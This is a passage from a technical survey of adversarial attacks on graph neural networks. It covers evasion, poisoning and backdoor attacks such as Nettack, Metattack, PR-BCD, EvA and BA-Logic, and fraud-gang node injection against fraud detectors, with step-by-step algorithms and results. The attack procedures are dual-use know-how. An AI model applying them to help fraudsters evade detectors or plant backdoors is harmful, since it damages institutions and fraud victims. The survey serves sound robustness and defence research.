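The test also measures the degree distribution of the whole graph rather than the change to the target. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree plus two, so an account with three links could gain five more. An analyst who looked at that account would see its links more than double, but the distribution over thousands of accounts would hardly change. Some later attacks therefore limit each node separately. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, for example, also test a rule that no node's degree may grow by more than half. Neither rule determines whether the changed node's old label is still correct.

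### What Nettack achieved in 2018

Zügner and colleagues tested the attack on two citation networks, Cora-ML with 2,810 papers and Citeseer with 2,110, and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. They randomly split each graph into labelled and unlabelled nodes five times. In each split they chose 40 correctly classified targets: the 10 the model classified most confidently, the 10 it classified least confidently, and 20 at random. They retrained the victim model on the changed graph after each attack, so the figures below describe poisoning. Direct attacks were also very successful when the GCN was not retrained.

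The attacker controlled the target itself in the direct attacks and five of its neighbours, chosen at random, in the influencer attacks. A random baseline linked the target to nodes of other classes, and a gradient baseline attacked the target directly. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 90% | 88% | 93% |
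| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient baseline, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random links to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, through neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Whether an attacker can change the target's own links matters far more than which search method they use. On the citation networks, adding random links from the target to nodes of other classes did slightly more damage than an optimised attack through its neighbours. Attacks through neighbours can even raise accuracy. DeepWalk, which learns from links alone, classified 63 per cent of the PolBlogs targets correctly on the clean graph and 91 per cent after such an attack.

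Direct attacks succeeded almost every time in large part because their budget was large. A PolBlogs blog has 27 links on average, so the attacker could make 29 changes for an average target. In the 2026 re-test by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack misled a fixed GCN on about 30 per cent of the Cora targets with only one changed link per target.

### Links as numbers between 0 and 1

Nettack attacks one target at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked all the test nodes at once with a shared budget of link changes. They went back to using gradients, but searched in many small steps so that later steps could correct earlier ones.

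Each pair of nodes gets a variable $s$, which is 1 if the attacker changes that pair and 0 if not. The changed graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ S$$

where $S$ holds the variables and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. $C$ is +1 where a link is missing and −1 where one exists, so $s = 1$ adds a missing link or removes an existing one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) lets every $s$ take any value from 0 to 1 during the search and repeats two operations. It first moves all the variables a short way along the gradient of the model's error. This may push some outside the range from 0 to 1, or push their total over the budget. The second operation, the projection, moves them to the nearest permitted values by subtracting the same number from every variable and cutting off the result at 0 and 1.

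Suppose the variables for four pairs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 after a gradient step. Their sum is 2.4, but the budget is 2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. The algorithm finds the number to subtract by repeatedly halving an interval.

At the end, PGD converts the fractions back into whole link changes by treating each fraction as a probability and drawing a random set of changes. Xu and colleagues drew 20 such sets and kept the most harmful one that stayed within the budget.

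The attacks could change 5 per cent of the links in Cora and Citeseer, which on Cora is about 270 changes, or one for every ten nodes. On Cora, PGD raised the share of misclassified test nodes from 18.2 to 28.0 per cent, while a greedy gradient attack raised it to 25.2 per cent. A heuristic called DICE, which deletes links within classes and adds links between them, reached only 18.9 per cent. On Citeseer, the best PGD variant raised the error from 28.9 to 37.1 per cent. The attacked GCN still classified 72 per cent of Cora's test nodes correctly, compared with the 55.1 per cent that Kipf and Welling measured for a model that ignores links, so using the graph still helped.

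### Searching large graphs in random blocks

PGD needs a variable and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. According to *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, the attack takes around 20 gigabytes on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. For a graph of 2.4 million products, the full table of pairs alone would take 24 terabytes.

The same paper introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a small random selection of pairs, the block, and changes the selection as it goes:

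1. Draw a block of random pairs, larger than the budget, and set their variables to 0.
2. Take a gradient step and project onto the budget, as in PGD, but only for the pairs in the block.
3. Keep the pairs with the largest values, replace the others with new random pairs, and return to step 2.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, fine-tune the remaining values and draw the final changes at random.

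Memory use then depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible links. The search never examines most pairs of nodes in a large graph, but it can miss the most harmful link and still work if it finds enough harmful ones. On small graphs, PR-BCD matched the version that considers every pair. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although extra rounds could make up for a small block.

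The paper also changed the quantity that the attack tries to raise. Earlier attacks on whole graphs mostly used the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Take two nodes in a problem with two classes. One is already misclassified with $p = 0.05$, and lowering this to 0.025 raises the loss by 0.69. The other is correctly classified with $p = 0.55$, and lowering this to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.20, although only this change produces a new error. Cross-entropy therefore leads the attacker to spend links on nodes that are already wrong. PR-BCD instead raises

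$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big)$$

where $c^*$ is the true class and $z_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$. This function is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens on both sides, so the budget goes mostly to nodes near the boundary. On PubMed, a greedy gradient attack lowered accuracy about twice as much after a similar change of loss.

On the product graph, changing roughly 2 per cent of the links pushed a GCN's accuracy below 60 per cent, about the level of a model that uses only node features. A version of the attack for single targets was run on a graph of 111 million papers, against a GNN designed for very large graphs. It succeeded on about 90 per cent of targets when the number of links it could change was limited to a quarter of each target's degree. In these tests, large graphs were more fragile than small ones, perhaps because they contain more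 nodes that would do harm if linked to a target.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the worst attack. A successful attack proves that the model can fail within the budget, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. The accuracy that remains after PR-BCD is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst possible attack.

### Searching without gradients

EvA showed how far that limit can be above the true value. It uses a genetic algorithm with a population of candidate attacks, each a list of links to change. In every generation, it applies each list to the graph and measures the model's accuracy. It then combines the most harmful lists, taking the first part of one and the rest of another, and changes some entries at random. The search needs no fractional links or gradients, and its memory use grows with the budget.

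EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 per cent more, on average, than the best earlier attack, usually PR-BCD. With about 5 per cent of links changed, it pushed many models, including some designed to resist attacks, below a baseline that uses only node features. On a graph of Amazon computer products, its advantage over PR-BCD was only one to four points. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained their models on a part of the graph without the test nodes, because a model that has seen the whole clean graph could resist evasion by memorising it.

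Most of EvA's improvement over a basic genetic search came from measuring accuracy directly instead of using a substitute loss. With 5 per cent of the links in Cora-ML changed, the basic search left accuracy at 78.9 per cent. Measuring accuracy directly lowered it to 54.0 per cent, and a smarter choice of random changes lowered it further to 53.0 per cent. For a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and doesn't show whether the attack is getting closer, so EvA uses the tanh loss instead. In these attacks, PR-BCD was better when only one link could be changed, and EvA was better with two or more. With up to 10 changes, PR-BCD failed on 16 of the Cora-ML targets and EvA on 2.

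The search requires running the model many times, each time on a differently altered graph, and knowing the true classes of the attacked nodes. A bank could run this search on its own model, but a fraudster who gets only one decision per real payment could not.

### Attacks on the spectrum

Another group of attacks estimates damage without using the model's errors. A graph's spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of a matrix built from its links, and it governs how a GCN smooths features across the graph. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021) proposed choosing the link changes that alter the spectrum most, either alone or combined with a white-box attack. Mafi and colleagues note that spectral attacks remain few. The deletions that Gany and colleagues tested showed that a large change to the matrix does not guarantee damage.

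In *SEA*, Wang (2025) used a spectral score to find fragile links in Cora and doubled the weight of the 10 per cent with the highest scores, without adding or removing any. A fraudster might do something similar by sending larger sums to existing partners. This lowered a GCN's accuracy by 1.2 points from 89.5 per cent, and that of two other models by 1.0 and 0.6 points. Doubling the weights of random links had almost no effect, so the score does identify sensitive links. But the damage is small next to the ten-point drop that PGD caused by changing half as many links.

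Other recent attacks change which links or nodes the search considers. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) chooses partners by their structural role in the graph. In the re-test by Ngo and colleagues, with a single changed link, the error rates it caused in a GCN on three citation networks were within three points of Nettack's. *PEANUT* (2026) uses eigenvectors to design a black-box attack that injects new nodes at prediction time, which is closer to what someone can do by opening new accounts. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) looks for attacks on graphs whose nodes carry text, where the victim may be a GNN or a language model that the attacker can reach only through an online service.

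### Why attacks transfer from a surrogate

Attackers who cannot see the real model can attack a surrogate and hope that the same changes mislead the real one. Nettack used a linear surrogate in this way to attack other models. After its direct attack on Cora-ML, a column network (another type of GNN) classified only 17 per cent of targets correctly, and DeepWalk 2 per cent.

The likely reason is that the models share both the data and the operation that the attack exploits. In any network that averages over neighbours, whatever its weights, a link to a node of another class moves the target's average towards that class. Models trained on the same labels also learn to associate similar features with each class, so links to the same nodes tend to be harmful in all of them.

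An attack computed on a surrogate model weakens as the surrogate differs more from the victim. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* compared PR-BCD, which attacked each victim directly, with SGA, which was computed on a linear GCN much like Nettack's surrogate. Both were tested on a citation graph of 169,000 papers, with a budget of link changes equal to a quarter of each target's degree. PR-BCD misled 91 per cent of targets and SGA 83 per cent when the victim was the linear GCN itself. When the victim was an ordinary GCN, the figures were 92 and 58 per cent. Most of the larger gap presumably comes from the mismatch between surrogate and victim.

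*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) found a similar pattern among models with built-in defences. Attacks computed on its own robust model were strong against other robust models but weak against undefended ones. Transferred attacks also needed large budgets. On Cora-ML, they had to change about 20 per cent of the links, far more than EvA needed with direct access, to push a GCN's accuracy below the 65 per cent of a feature-only model.

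Researchers disagree about the best surrogate. *TDGIA* (2021), which studied injected nodes, found that attacks computed on a plain GCN transferred best. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks computed on attention models transferred best, and that attention models were among the hardest to mislead with attacks computed on other models. The type of graph also matters. On two heterophilous graphs in Ngo and colleagues' tests, a single link chosen by Nettack misled a GCN on at most 3 per cent of targets, while PR-BCD with a GCN as its surrogate misled it on 58 and 70 per cent. Nettack's linear surrogate may be a poor guide on such graphs.

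Attackers also rarely have the whole graph. When Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the 10 per cent of Cora-ML nearest to the target, its direct attack still did considerable damage but needed more changes. Its influencer attack needed about 75 per cent of the graph.

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with an attacker who never queries the victim and sees only the links of the target nodes, the targets' true classes, and the features of the targets, their neighbours and some possible new partners. The graphs have several types of node and link, such as papers, authors and venues. The attacker trains a surrogate on this data, then replaces links with others of the same type, so each target keeps the same number of links of every type. This closes the gap that Nettack's degree test left open. Gao and colleagues report success rates competitive with earlier attacks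 on five victim models and under three defences. These assumptions are closer to a fraud ring's position, since its members know their own payments and which of their accounts are fraudulent. But the surrogate learns only from the targets' labels, so a lone fraudster with one account would have only one training example.

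## What changes when the graph is corrupted before training?

In an evasion attack, the weights are fixed, so a false link affects only nodes within a few steps of it. A false link added before training can also change the weights, which the model uses for every node.

Suppose a simple model averages the number of disputed payments across an account and its neighbours, and flags the account if the average exceeds a threshold. It learns the threshold from two labelled accounts, as the midpoint between their averages. The honest account and its only neighbour have no disputes, while the fraudulent account and its only neighbour have six each, so the averages are 0 and 6 and the threshold is 3. A third, unlabelled account and its only neighbour have four disputes each, so the model flags the third account.

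Before training, the owner of the third account uses two other accounts, with eight disputes each, to pay the honest labelled account. The honest account's average rises to (0 + 0 + 8 + 8)/4 = 4, the threshold rises to 5, and the third account passes, although its own record and links haven't changed. If the owner had made these payments after training, the threshold would have stayed at 3 and the model would still have flagged the third account.

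### One optimisation problem inside another

To measure the damage a changed graph would do in such an attack, the attacker first has to work out which weights the model would learn from it. Training is itself an optimisation problem, so the attack has two levels, as in the formula of Jin and colleagues, with the changed graph at both levels. The changed links affect the damage directly, because the model averages over them when it makes predictions, and indirectly, through the weights. An evasion attack has only the direct effect.

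This attack needs no access to the training process when the training and test nodes lie in one graph, because any link the attacker adds before the next training run becomes training data. Labels are also scarce in this setting, so most links used in training belong to nodes the model still has to classify.

The attacker wants the model to fail on the unlabelled nodes but usually doesn't know their true classes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) tests two substitutes for the missing labels. The first method maximises the error on the labelled nodes, since a model that cannot fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere too. The second trains a model on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true classes, and maximises the error against those. The second method requires the attacker to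 see the test nodes and their links, and it did better on average when the number of changed links was limited to 5 per cent of the total.

### Metattack

Their attack, now known as Metattack, was the first poisoning attack designed to lower a GNN's accuracy on the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a set of parameters and calculates how the error after training would respond to a small change in each entry. Training is a sequence of small steps, and each step depends on the graph, so the attacker can differentiate through all of them. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $T$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is the step size, then

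$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(A, \theta_t)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the attacker's loss. The term $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial A$ is the gradient that an evasion attack would use. The other term adds the effect of the links on the weights, which builds up from zero because the random starting weights do not depend on the graph.

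The attack uses Nettack's linear surrogate, with the final conversion to probabilities put back, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start again from random weights and train for 100 steps on the current graph, keeping the weights from every step.
3. Calculate the gradient above for every pair of nodes, and reverse its sign for pairs that already have a link, since the only possible change there is to remove it.
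4. Change the pair with the highest value, provided that the change passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without links.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The calculation needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, so an ordinary graphics card could handle only about 20,000 nodes.

Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on the same three graphs as Nettack. They labelled 10 per cent of the nodes, chose the changes without access to the real model, and then trained a GCN on the changed graph. The table gives the share of unlabelled nodes that the GCN misclassified at each budget, which is the number of changes allowed as a percentage of the graph's links.

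| | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6% | 17.0% | 24.5% | 34.5% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| PolBlogs | 6.4% | 11.4% | 22.5% | 26.1% |

Changing 1 per cent of the links did little harm on the two citation networks. With 5 per cent changed (about 190 links on Citeseer), the GCN did worse than a logistic regression that used only the papers' words. On PubMed, Zügner and Günnemann used an approximation that takes less computation and does not differentiate through training. Changing 5 per cent of the links this way raised the error from 13.8 to 16.4 per cent.

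Almost all of the damage came through the trained weights. When the attack ignored the effect of the links on training and used only $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial A$, the error on Cora-ML with a 5 per cent budget was 17.2 per cent, barely above the clean figure. In another test, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25 per cent of the links in a version of Cora-ML and tested the weights from each graph on both graphs. Weights from the clean graph gave 85 per cent accuracy on the clean graph and 83 per cent on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph gave 52 per cent on the clean graph and 40 per cent on the poisoned one. Correcting the links after training would therefore not repair the model, which would have to be retrained.

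The chosen changes mostly follow the pattern expected from homophily. On Cora-ML, 71 per cent were new links between papers of different classes and 15 per cent were deletions within a class. But this pattern does not explain the damage. The heuristic DICE knows every true class and makes only these two types of change, yet with the same budget it raised the error only to 18.0 per cent. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the added links with the original ones by the degrees of the nodes they join and by their position in the graph, and found no clear difference. They did not establish why the added links do so much damage.

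The attack was much weaker when the attacker saw less of the graph. When the attacker saw a subgraph of 30 per cent of the nodes and had a 10 per cent budget, the GCN's error rose to 21.2 per cent on Cora-ML, and only from 28.5 to 28.7 per cent on Citeseer. Metattack also never reverses a change that turns out to be poor. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes a later attack, Meta-PGD, which still uses the gradient through training but searches over fractional links, as PGD does, so it can revise early choices.

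### Reusing evasion changes, and attacking twice

An attacker can avoid the two-level problem by choosing links that mislead a fixed model and hoping they still work after retraining, as Zügner and colleagues did with Nettack. When Ngo and colleagues allowed one changed link per target, Nettack misled a fixed GCN on 29.6 per cent of the Cora targets and a retrained one on 33.5 per cent. On Citeseer the figures were 28.1 and 36.4 per cent. Retraining alone may explain some of this increase. The original model had classified all the targets correctly, some only narrowly, so a second training run would probably get a few wrong even on the clean graph. For PR-BCD, the two figures were within one percentage point of each other on both graphs.

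Reuse works well against single targets because the false link is still next to the target when the model makes its prediction, whatever weights it has learned. When an attack targets many nodes at once, whether evasion or poisoning does more damage depends on the graph and the number of nodes attacked. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), which tests models that combine a GNN with a language model, describes poisoning as more damaging. In *Poisoning × Evasion*, Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) found this on only some graphs.

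They also tested an attacker who changes the graph both before and after training. The simple version spends half the budget on poisoning and the other half on evasion. In the joint version, every step of the poisoning search includes a simulated evasion attack, so the attacker looks for changes that will make the trained model easy to mislead later. Both versions use PR-BCD for the search. The total budget was 5 per cent of the links in every case. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on the test nodes, which make up a tenth of each graph. The last column shows the result of whichever combined attack did more damage.

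| | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| Cora, test nodes added after training | 75% | 42% | 68% | 30% |
| CiteSeer | 68% | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| CiteSeer, test nodes added after training | 67% | 41% | 62% | 33% |
| PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |

Poisoning lost most of its effect when the test nodes joined the graph after training. A bank that trains on last year's accounts and scores new ones is closer to this case. But attacking the graph both before and after training was effective even when the test nodes joined later.

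On PubMed, the poisoned GCN's accuracy was 12 per cent, while guessing among the three classes would give about a third, so training on the corrupted graph had made it worse than guessing. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of labels. Only 60 of PubMed's 19,717 nodes were labelled, and a poisoning attack can block or redirect the flow of information from them to the rest. Evasion has to mislead the test nodes more or less one by one, so it weakens as the test set grows, while poisoning on PubMed weakened much less.

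The attacker in these tests is very strong, with access to the whole graph at both stages and a budget of at least one change per test node on Cora. The combined attack did not always do more damage than evasion alone. Against a graph attention network on Cora, evasion alone lowered accuracy to 22 per cent, while the combined attack lowered it to 29 per cent.

### Backdoors

Metattack lowers accuracy everywhere, which the model's owner may notice before using the model. A backdoor attack instead aims for a model that works normally except when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. On a graph, the trigger is usually a small group of linked nodes. Before training, the attacker links a copy of the trigger to each of a few training nodes and changes those nodes' labels to the class the attacker wants the model to predict. Training then associates the trigger with that class. After training,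 the attacker links the trigger to any other node to get the same prediction. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) gives an example from Facebook, where a company's page passes for a government page after a handful of malicious accounts follow it.

The simplest trigger is a single node. Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, attacked models that predict whether two nodes should be linked. They created one node with the rarest features in the graph, linked it to both nodes in selected unlinked pairs in the training data, and marked those pairs as linked. After training, linking the planted node to two unconnected nodes made the model predict a link between them in over 88 per cent of cases. The attack changed about 1 per cent of the training data and lowered ordinary accuracy by less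 than one point.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, tested four backdoor attacks on node classification. On Cora, they used 80 per cent of the graph for training and linked three-node triggers to only ten victim nodes, one trigger per node. They then linked triggers to half the test nodes and used the other half to measure ordinary accuracy.

| Attack on Cora | Triggered nodes given the attacker's class | Accuracy on clean nodes | Accuracy without the attack |
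|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, one universal pattern | 49.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| GTA, a pattern adapted to each victim | 97.9% | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| UGBA, features similar to the victim's | 94.1% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| DPGBA, features typical of the whole graph | 94.4% | 80.7% | 83.7% |

The three stronger attacks reduced ordinary accuracy on Cora by 3 to 8 points, a drop that a careful owner might notice. Across all four attacks and four graphs, the average success rate was 85 per cent and the average loss of accuracy was only 1.6 points. In a separate test, DPGBA reached a success rate of 75 per cent with a single trigger node per victim.

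Attackers who cannot alter labels have a harder task, because they can attach triggers only to nodes that already have the desired class. The model can classify those nodes correctly from their ordinary features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. When Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, ran the older attacks under this restriction, GTA's success rate on Cora was 32 per cent and UGBA's was 68 per cent. Their own attack, BA-Logic, picks training nodes that a clean model is uncertain about and designs triggers that influence a surrogate model's prediction more than the node's real neighbours do. BA-Logic's success rate was 98.5 per cent, and the poisoned model's ordinary accuracy was 83.6 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for a clean model.

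### Who could poison a real training graph

The restriction on labels matters in practice because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, attackers can easily register accounts and connect them to other users but can hardly alter a platform's labels for fake accounts, which are kept in a protected system. BA-Logic needs only new accounts and links, although the attacker still has to choose which labelled accounts to link to. Metattack needs far more access, since its attacker sees the training labels and can change links between strangers.

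*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that evasion is easier to launch than poisoning, because sending friend requests from bots on Facebook is easier than gaining access to how Facebook trains its models. The distinction is less clear if the platform trains on its own records, since today's friend requests then become part of the next training graph.

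People who supply data or models have more power than ordinary users. Sun and colleagues note that backdoors often arise when someone trains on a third party's dataset or adopts a third party's model. Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting who can write to the training graph. That is feasible for a research dataset but harder for a payment network, where customers' activity creates the graph. Researchers have also proved limits on what poisoning can achieve, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers changes to both labels and links.

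### Retraining on fresh data

Retraining helps only if the false links are gone from the data or no longer have much influence. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, models retrained on a graph that still contained the false links made no fewer errors. Deleting the suspicious nodes first may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues' defence found 95 per cent of the victims and 91 per cent of the trigger nodes on average, but when they deleted these and retrained normally, the triggers still worked on 66 per cent of nodes. Apparently the few remaining examples were enough to teach the model the trigger. The success rate fell to 0.55 per cent only after they also trained the model not to give the attacker's class to the nodes they had found.

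Poisoning is harder in graphs that record when each link appeared. According to *LoReTTA* (2025), a poisoning attack on such graphs, earlier changes quickly lose influence as new links arrive, and attackers cannot see the future links their changes will compete with. A fraudster targeting a bank that trains on recent payments would therefore have to keep making false ones.

An owner who suspects a backdoor can also continue training the model on a small set of clean data, but *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) reports that this needs a lot of clean data to work and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. With enough clean data, this further training is close to retraining from scratch, which removes the backdoor fairly easily.

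Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, studied models that learn in stages and use methods such as replaying old examples to avoid forgetting earlier stages. They split CoraFull, a larger citation network with 70 classes, into 35 stages of two classes each and planted a backdoor in the first stage only. With one of these methods, the trigger from GTA worked on only 3 per cent of nodes after the last stage, while their own attack still worked on 98.7 per cent. The model's average accuracy under their attack was 77.9 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for a clean model.

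BadGCL chooses a trigger whose effect on the weights resembles that of the clean first-stage data, so methods that preserve what the model learned in that stage also preserve the backdoor. The comparison with GTA may make BadGCL look stronger than it is, because the GTA model's average accuracy was only 16 per cent, which suggests that GTA was badly suited to this kind of training. Li and colleagues also let the attacker control all of the first-stage training, which a model supplier could do but a customer could not.

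Fresh data directly counteract a backdoor only if they include correctly labeled nodes that carry the trigger. A bank would get such examples when investigators uncover a fraud that used the trigger, after the backdoor had already worked at least once.

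## Can fraud rings, bots and money launderers mislead graph-based detectors?

Nettack, Metattack and PR-BCD may change any link in the graph. A fraudster can change far fewer and cannot, for example, make two strangers pay each other. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker may have no right to edit existing links, yet can still create accounts and connect them to existing users. Even the attacker's own history is hard to erase. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023), Wang, Dou and colleagues let their simulated attackers share more posts but never withdraw a share, because the platform may keep a record of it after the user deletes it.

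Node injection stays within these limits because every new link has a new node on at least one end. The attacker can't change links between other people's accounts but can choose the new nodes' features. In the plain-average example, the target lost its flag after gaining one neighbour with a value of −6, which was possible only if such an account existed. An attacker who injects nodes can create that account instead of having to find one.

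Some links still need another person's cooperation. Anyone can pay a shop, but the shop decides whether to send money back, and a friendship on a social network usually needs both sides to agree. Pure node injection also leaves out the links that fraudsters can easily add from accounts they already own. The studies of bots and fake news below include these links.

### Detectors built to see through camouflage

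Fraudsters were camouflaging themselves long before researchers began attacking fraud detectors. They link to honest users and imitate those users' records. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) gives the example of spammers who add special characters to their text to mislead text-based detectors. Fraud is also rare, which makes it even easier for an ordinary GCN to average away the evidence.

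That paper introduced CARE-GNN, which scores how similar each neighbour is to the node it is classifying and averages only the more similar ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, sets how many neighbours to keep. PC-GNN (2021) also selects neighbours, using a learned measure of distance, and balances the two classes during training so that the common one doesn't dominate. GAGA (2023) keeps all the neighbours but sorts them into groups, for example by known label and by distance. It averages each group separately and passes the results to a transformer, a type of network that learns how much weight to give each input.

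Grouping helps in the plain-average example. The target has two partners with a value of 1, and adding two new shops at −1 lowers the overall average from 0.5 to −0.1. Suppose the bank already knows that both partners are fraudulent. In GAGA, the new shops have no label yet, so they enter the unlabelled group, and the average of the known fraudsters stays at 1. The shops can still influence the prediction through the unlabelled group.

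Selecting similar neighbours is riskier in this example because the target's own value of −0.5 is closer to the shops' −1 than to its partners' 1. A filter that compared these values directly would keep the shops and drop the partners. CARE-GNN reduces this problem by learning from labelled examples which nodes count as similar, but an attacker who chooses the features of new nodes can still try to make them pass the filter.

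CARE-GNN did better than earlier detectors on two real fraud datasets. The fraudsters in those datasets had disguised themselves, but not specifically to defeat CARE-GNN.

### A fraud gang that adds its own nodes

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) describe their attacks on GNN-based fraud detectors as the first. Their method, MonTi, is meant to make a whole gang's fraud look benign at once, and they tested it on three graphs.

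| | News | Reviews | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each node is | a news article | a Yelp review | a medical insurance claim |
| Nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
| Fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| Links | 3.87 million | 3.85 million | 0.91 million |
| New nodes per gang, on average | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| New links per gang, on average | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

In the news graph, a link joins two articles that several of the same Twitter users shared. In the review graph, a link joins two reviews by the same user, or two reviews of the same product that have the same star rating or were posted in the same month. An insurance company supplied the claims for the third graph, and its experts defined the links between them. A gang is a set of fraudulent nodes with something in common, such as fake articles that one user tweeted or fake reviews of one product in one month. In the test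 data, the average gang had about 12 articles in the news graph, five reviews in the review graph and six claims in the insurance graph.

The budget depends on the gang's surroundings, which Choi and colleagues treat as a sign of its resources. If $B$ is the number of gang members plus their direct neighbours, and $\bar{B}$ is the average of $B$ over all gangs, then the gang may add

$$\Delta = \max\big(\lfloor \rho \min(B, \bar{B}) + 0.5 \rfloor,\, 1\big) \text{ nodes and } \eta = \Delta \cdot \max\big(\lfloor \min(d_T,\, \xi \bar{d}) + 0.5 \rfloor,\, 1\big) \text{ links.}$$

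Here $d_T$ is the average degree of the gang's members and $\bar{d}$ is that of the whole graph. The brackets and the added 0.5 round to the nearest whole number. The setting $\rho$ was 0.05 on the news and review graphs, which allows one new node for every 20 in the gang's neighbourhood, and 0.2 on the insurance graph. The setting $\xi$ keeps new nodes from having conspicuously many links by limiting them to about a tenth of the usual degree on the news graph and half on the other two.

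The attack is an evasion attack. The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model, such as a GCN, on the clean graph.
2. Pick up to 128 candidate nodes within two links of the gang.
3. Feed the gang, the candidates and the new nodes into a transformer, which produces the features and links of all the new nodes together.
4. Give every new node one link to a gang member, then spend the remaining links on the pairs with the highest scores, which may join new nodes to the gang, to candidates or to one another.

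The transformer learns from the surrogate's scores. Its loss for each gang member is the amount by which the fraud score exceeds the benign score, or zero once the surrogate classifies the member as benign, so training focuses on members still classified as fraudsters. Most earlier injection attacks added nodes one at a time and gave each the same number of links.

The table shows the share of gang members that each detector classified as benign, before and after an attack computed on a GCN. Larger gangs count for more in the averages.

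| | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| Reviews | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Insurance | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

On the news graph, CARE-GNN caught 52 per cent of the gangs' articles before the attack and less than 12 per cent after it. On the insurance graph, it still caught 81 per cent after the attack. Choi and colleagues suggest that the attack worked better on the news graph because that graph is denser and has larger gangs, which gives the attacker more ways to arrange the new nodes. They also suggest that the insurance claims' yes-or-no features restrict the attacker more than features that can take any value.

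The specialised detectors resisted attack much better than ordinary GNNs on the insurance graph. When Choi and colleagues attacked ordinary GNNs there, using a surrogate of the same type as the target, the GCN's miss rate rose from 27.7 to 99.5 per cent and a graph attention network's from 16.8 to 100 per cent. Under the same conditions, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose only to 26.8 per cent and PC-GNN's to 20.6 per cent.

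Knowing the type of detector did little to help the attacker. On the news graph, a matching surrogate raised CARE-GNN's misses to 90.2 per cent, barely more than a GCN surrogate did. On the review graph, misses reached only 31.9 per cent with the matching surrogate, against 55.6 per cent with the GCN surrogate. A GCN responds smoothly to every link, whereas CARE-GNN drops some neighbours entirely, which probably makes it harder to learn an attack from CARE-GNN's scores.

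GAGA resisted attack best on the news and review graphs. Choi and colleagues tested MonTi with parts removed, and the results help to explain why. When they copied the new articles' features from random real articles, CARE-GNN's miss rate on the news graph still reached 78 per cent, but GAGA's rose only from 21.7 to 25.7 per cent. With designed features and random links, the rates were 80 per cent for CARE-GNN and 39 per cent for GAGA. The attack on GAGA therefore depended mostly on the new nodes' features, whereas CARE-GNN failed badly in both tests.

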